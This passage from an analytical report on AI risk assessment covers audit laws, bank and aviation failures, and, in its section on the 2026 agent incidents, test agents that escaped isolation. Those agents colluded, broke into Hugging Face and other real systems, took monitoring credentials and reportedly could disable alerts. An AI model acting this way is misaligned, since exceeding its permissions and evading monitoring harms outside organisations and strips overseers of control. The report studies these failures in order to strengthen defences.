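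OpenAI replies that embedded assessment has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can also get some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. This is more than most outside evaluators have had. But Altman had promised "employee-like access", and assessors need permission for most conversations with staff, which employees normally don't. The critics are right that the agreements give less access than he promised, even if the agreements turn out to be a useful start.

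### The dispute over three dismissed researchers

Trust between OpenAI and outside assessors was already low because of a dispute in October. The company had just dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that, according to people familiar with the matter, OpenAI accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

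Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, an AI hosting company. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three called on OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and warned of a chilling effect on former colleagues.

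OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. As quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their letter. It also said it agreed with the researchers on preserving the ability to monitor models and remained committed to embedded assessors. AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company did not give more specific reasons for firing them.

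The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. An employee who passes confidential files to an outsider without permission is an insider risk, even if the outsider works on safety. But if staff can't tell which conversations with an assessor could get them fired, they will probably say as little as possible, and the assessor will miss things that only staff know. A developer could reduce both problems by writing down what staff may share with each assessor and giving staff a channel to the assessor that managers can't read. It could also have someone outside the management chain review any dismissal over contact with an assessor.

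### What the law requires

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, is the first US state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*. The audit requirement uses the same size thresholds as California's SB 53. Developers must publish a redacted summary and give the full report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

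The auditor checks whether the developer complies with its own safety framework. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, that framework must cover internal governance and security for model weights, so the fictional audit above would be in scope. The list of required subjects doesn't mention unapproved use of the company's own chips. An auditor would also have less to find if the developer had promised little in its framework. The law has rules on auditors' expertise and financial conflicts, but the developer hires the auditor rather than being assigned one centrally, as Gujarat tried.

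OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. TechNet, an industry association, objected to requiring private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, answered that specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. TechNet's objection is reasonable for questions such as whether a catastrophic risk is acceptable, but much weaker for questions such as whether 50 or 64 people can read the weights.

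Two Californian bills from 2025 dealt with outside checks on AI companies, and neither had become law by the end of that year. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI companies' safety, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries. If developers could choose between certifiers, the most lenient one might attract the most customers. AB 1405 would make AI auditors register with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct, but it would not require frontier developers to hire an auditor.

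In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require an independent organisation to decide whether a developer's safety protocols keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. That question is broader than the one in Illinois and harder to answer consistently. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that OpenAI supported the audit requirement but hadn't endorsed the whole bill, which was still before lawmakers.

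In the voluntary White House accord of 29 September, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. This wording lets them choose an evaluator instead of an auditor, and an evaluator can study one model for six weeks without reaching a conclusion about the company. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord.

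## Why recurring assessments fail

An auditor can confirm that a company runs its assessment cycle on schedule and still miss that one step has stopped working. Court records, official inquiries and companies' own reviews document four ways this happens. These failures need different remedies. For example, TD Bank's internal auditors had already complained, so another audit might have changed little.

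| Where the cycle breaks | Case | What the organisation knew beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring stays the same while the risks change | TD Bank, 2014–2024 | Which transactions its software ignored |
| A recorded weakness stays open | Equifax, 2015–2017 | That it had a backlog of more than 8,500 known flaws |
| A document takes the place of analysis | Nimrod aircraft, 2001–2006 | Little, because the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe |
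| The risk lies outside the assessment's scope | OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests, 2026 | Some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs; Anthropic apparently had none |

### TD Bank: monitoring that nobody updated

TD Bank, one of the largest banks in the US, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and to breaking the Bank Secrecy Act. Its software for detecting money laundering skipped all domestic automated clearing house transfers (the electronic payments behind most US payrolls and bills), most cheques and many other kinds of transaction. According to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.*, the bank did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, between 1 January 2018 and 12 April 2024. Three money laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023, one of them with help from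 five employees.

TD Bank had chosen to leave these transactions out of its monitoring. In a court filing, the Department of Justice says TD made no substantive update to the monitoring system from at least 2014 through 2022, even to close gaps it knew about, while its business grew in volume and risk. The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* describes how the bank postponed and cancelled projects to keep to a "flat cost paradigm". ASIS International's *TD Bank Pled Guilty* notes that federal regulators and TD's internal audit group had both raised concerns about the monitoring.

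Two figures would have revealed the problem in any month: the share of transactions that reached the monitoring system, about 8%, and the date when somebody last added a monitoring rule. An AI developer needs the first figure because its coverage can fall sharply even if nobody turns off any monitoring. Suppose a developer's classifiers check all 100 million daily exchanges on its chat service. The developer then launches an agent product without classifiers, and within a year that product handles 300 million exchanges a day. The classifiers still check every exchange on the chat service, but that is now only 25% of the company's total.

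Measuring coverage would have been enough at Anthropic, where nobody knew about the gap on the feedback platforms, but not at TD, whose managers already knew about the problem and didn't want to pay for the fix. The company therefore has to report its coverage to someone who isn't responsible for the budget, such as a board committee, and set a level below which it must restrict the service. No published comparison seems to show that banks with such a rule catch more laundering. TD's plea agreement requires an independent monitor and $1.8 billion in penalties, which may well improve the bank's programme, but one bank's improvement under that much pressure would be weak evidence that the rule works elsewhere.

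### Equifax: known weaknesses that stayed open

Equifax, a US credit reporting agency, had a list of its weaknesses and didn't work through it. In 2015 it adopted its first standalone policy on patching (installing fixes for known software flaws) and then audited its own performance. The audit found a backlog of more than 8,500 unpatched flaws, over 1,000 of them on systems that outsiders could reach, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *How Equifax Neglected Cybersecurity and Suffered a Devastating Data Breach*. *US Senate delivers scathing report on Equifax breach* (Bushell-Embling, 2019) reports that the audit also showed Equifax wasn't following its new policy, and that the company never ran another audit to check whether this had changed.

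In March 2017 the US government warned companies about a serious flaw in Apache Struts, a widely used piece of web software. Equifax emailed the warning on but left out the developer responsible for the affected system, as the law firm Willkie's *Senate report criticizes Equifax’s approach to cybersecurity* (2019) explains. Attackers used the flaw to get in that May, and by the time Equifax noticed them at the end of July, they had taken data on more than 145 million Americans.

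The problem with the missing email could recur in any programme that relies on named owners. If the manager in the sample entry changes jobs and nobody updates the register, an alert about the vendor platform will go to someone who can no longer revoke a key. A developer can catch this by sending each owner a test alert every month and recording who responds.

A large backlog is an obvious sign, but people can get used to it. The age of the oldest serious open finding is harder to dismiss. Suppose a developer gets 100 new actions a quarter and completes 95 of them on time. The other five may be the ones that take the most work, such as changing who can load the weights. If nobody ever completes those, the developer will have 40 of them after two years, and its completion rate will still look healthy at 95%.

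To prevent this, a developer can decide in advance what happens if an action misses its deadline. For a serious weakness, the default could be to take the system offline.

The Senate investigation offers some evidence that better record-keeping and faster fixes help prevent breaches. The investigators compared Equifax with its two main competitors, Experian and TransUnion, which had the same public warning about a flaw in Apache Struts. Both competitors had a better idea of what software they ran, scanned it more often and dealt with the flaw faster. Neither reported a comparable breach. Three companies are too few to show what made the difference, and the attackers may have found Equifax first, but most inquiries into failures don't include any comparison.

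### Nimrod: a safety case without the analysis

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most probably leaked and ignited on a hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the independent review published in 2009, concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident.

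BAE Systems, which supported the Nimrod, and a Ministry of Defence project team produced the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. According to Haddon-Cave, those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the work as a paperwork exercise. BAE left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that it had finished. QinetiQ approved the work without reading BAE's reports.

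Counting the open hazards would have shown that the work was incomplete, but it would have been harder to notice that the people writing the case had already decided on the answer. AI developers could make the same mistake with much less excuse, since their best models have been in use for months rather than decades. The absence of a known catastrophe so far is weak evidence about a model that staff received last week.

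Haddon-Cave recommended shorter safety cases, written in-house by people who know the aircraft, and wanted to call them "risk cases" to encourage the people writing them to look for danger. In 2011, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson similarly proposed that people try to show that a system is unsafe, because those who set out to show that it's safe tend to look for confirming evidence. Both ideas are sensible, but neither has much evidence behind it. The UK created a new military aviation regulator in 2010, so even a fall in accidents afterwards couldn't be credited to better documents alone.

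Planting mistakes is a more direct way to find out whether reviewers are checking a risk report carefully. Suppose a developer plants 10 mistakes in a draft, such as an access count that doesn't match the records. The reviewers find 4 of them, along with 12 real mistakes. If they found the same share of both, the draft contained 12 / 0.4 = 30 real mistakes, and 18 remain. A reviewer who finds none of the planted mistakes probably hasn't read the draft closely. Software engineers have used this method since the 1970s to estimate how many bugs they have missed. The estimate is too low if the planted mistakes are easier to find than the real ones, and nobody seems to have tested the method on AI risk reports.

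Developers could also track how often an assessment changes a decision. If 40 consecutive safety documents of the kind OpenAI plans for training runs led to approval with no changes, either the runs were all very safe or the documents made no difference. Having people who didn't write the documents re-examine a random sample would help determine which.

### The 2026 agent incidents: risks outside the scope

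Until July 2026, OpenAI treated the environments in which it tested its models' hacking skills as isolated. It ran these tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to find out the worst the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company intended most of the agents to work separately and some to have no internet access. But agents found ways to communicate and to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to their test questions.

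Before the incident, OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of models in many training runs and in most internal coding work. This monitoring could have helped, but OpenAI didn't run it on these evaluations. Its programme had left out the place where models had the fewest safeguards, much as Anthropic's had left out its feedback platforms.

There were several earlier signs. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the dates.

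| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff on call trace it to an evaluation and advise that it needn't stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over an internal service |
| 7 July | Evaluations resume with new restrictions |
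| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity, and it stops the evaluation |

The leaders who handled the July outage hadn't understood why the message board mattered, although another team had seen it in use about six weeks earlier. A weekly meeting about unexplained behaviour might have brought the two groups together. The response on 5 July also resembles a failure to fix a known weakness, because OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and restarted the tests before it understood what the agents had been doing.

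Another sign was that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. OpenAI now trains its models to report a broken or impossible task, or to stop safely, instead of trying increasingly risky methods.

The outside review had a narrow scope too. METR and Redwood Research examined how the agents behaved from 7 to 13 July, a period that OpenAI had chosen (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). That was enough to study how about 1,200 agents worked together, but it excluded the sightings in May and the decision on 27 June. For those, outsiders have to rely mainly on OpenAI's account, even though OpenAI had earlier omitted a risk from its own assessment.

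OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations (Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a supplier's configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic concedes that it had no warning of such severe misbehaviour from its pre-release audits, and it has since added a test with a misconfigured task that a model can't solve within the rules.

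Isolation alone wouldn't have prevented every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

A developer can guard against such omissions by listing the assumptions behind each assessment and giving each one an owner and a test. To test the assumption that an environment can't reach the internet, the developer could run a harmless program inside it that tries to connect to an outside address every few minutes and raises an alert if it succeeds. This would probably have caught the configuration mistake in Anthropic's case. It might not have worked at OpenAI, where the agents relied on flaws nobody knew about, so a developer also has to monitor what agents do.

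OpenAI has since moved risky work into more isolated environments and extended its monitoring to all evaluations and training runs in which its stronger models use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, an evaluation could continue unless someone decided that it was dangerous enough to stop.

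The evidence for the new monitoring is encouraging but comes from OpenAI. When the company replayed records of the July incident, the system raised an alert about half an hour after the agents got out and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today. That test was easier than a new incident would be, because OpenAI had already studied the July incident and used what it learned to improve its monitors. The September case, in which an alert came within 15 minutes while a model was still in training, is better evidence because nobody knew in advance what the monitors would need to catch. Even with that quick alert, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports.

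Monitoring can also fail when the systems it covers are compromised. In July the agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)). An employee with the same access could hide misuse too, so the monitoring team should keep the monitoring tools' passwords and records away from the research systems.

### Late notice to Australia and California's suit

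Once a developer discovers an incident, it also has to tell the people affected. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the attack, but took longer to tell Australia. According to California's complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. OpenAI learned in August of access involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later.

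OpenAI may have needed some of that time to work out what its agents had done, but Australian officials could have been checking their own logs meanwhile. A developer could track how many days each suspected intrusion has gone unreported to the affected organisation, and require a short first notice within 72 hours, even if some details later turn out to be wrong. Since 2018, EU data protection law has set a 72-hour deadline for reporting many personal data breaches to regulators, so the idea is workable. But faster notice might not have reduced the harm in this case.

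California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI:

- misled the public about how closely it controlled and monitored its tests
- broke its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped
- obstructed the state's investigation by handing over little beyond public material and redacted messages

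No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI, quoted in NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has engaged constructively with the state.

The two sides also give different accounts of how OpenAI found out. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In OpenAI's published account, its own alert on 19 July started the investigation, and a conversation with Hugging Face the next day helped confirm the connection. The difference matters for judging OpenAI's monitoring, although in both accounts OpenAI found out roughly a week after the intrusion began.

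According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and the complaint doesn't make clear how serious most of them were. The number is also hard to judge without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran. Eighty cases in 10,000 runs would be one in 125, while 80 in 10 million would be one in 125,000. Anthropic's figure of six runs in 141,006 is more useful for estimating risk because it includes the total, even though Anthropic did the counting.

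The suit could make it more expensive for developers to ignore such signs, but probably not through fines alone. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted one violation per incident, 80 incidents would cost each defendant $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could also count violations differently and reach a much larger total. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and return any profits from them. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the attorney general cites OpenAI's report in October that agents in internal use could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If they can, the extra monitoring since July is less reassuring than the replay test suggests.

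### What the successful programmes could tell us

All of these cases were chosen because something went badly wrong, which is a reasonable objection to drawing lessons from them. Investigators search a failed company for warning signs, find some, and conclude that the signs predicted the failure, even though companies that didn't fail may have had as many.

For example, suppose 80 out of 100 companies have a long backlog of unpatched flaws. Four of those 80 suffer a breach, and so does one of the 20 without a backlog. Both rates are 5%, so in this example a backlog doesn't help predict a breach. But investigators who looked only at the five breaches would find a backlog in 80% of them and might well blame it.

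The same problem arises in judging the response to the 27 June alert. In hindsight, letting the evaluation continue looks like a serious mistake. Judging whether that decision was unreasonable at the time would require knowing how many similar alerts OpenAI's staff had already investigated and correctly dismissed.

The cases still show that these failures can happen in organisations with auditors and written procedures. Some remedies, such as sending a test alert or checking that an environment is offline, take so little effort that a developer needn't wait for strong evidence before adopting them. More disruptive remedies, such as taking a product offline whenever a deadline passes, need stronger evidence.

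Comparing serious incidents across AI developers won't show any time soon whether a risk assessment programme works. If a programme cut the yearly chance of a serious incident from 10% to 5%, a study would need about 430 company-years with the programme and another 430 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Six developers would need more than 140 years to supply that much data.

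Smaller outcomes, such as the share of planted misuse attempts that a developer catches, are easier to study. Detecting an improvement in that share from 60% to 80% would take only about 80 attempts before the change and 80 after. Several developers could introduce the same safeguard on different, randomly chosen dates and report coverage, time to fix a weakness and detection of planted attempts in the same way. They would also have to report results that showed no improvement, or the data would have the same selection bias as threat reports.

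Some of the missing evidence may already exist in older industries. US bank examiners assess anti-money-laundering programmes at banks with and without public scandals, but their findings are mostly confidential. Regulators could match those findings to later enforcement cases and publish the results without naming the banks. That would at least show whether examiners' warnings about outdated monitoring, like the ones TD Bank received, usually come before serious laundering or are common at banks where none follows.
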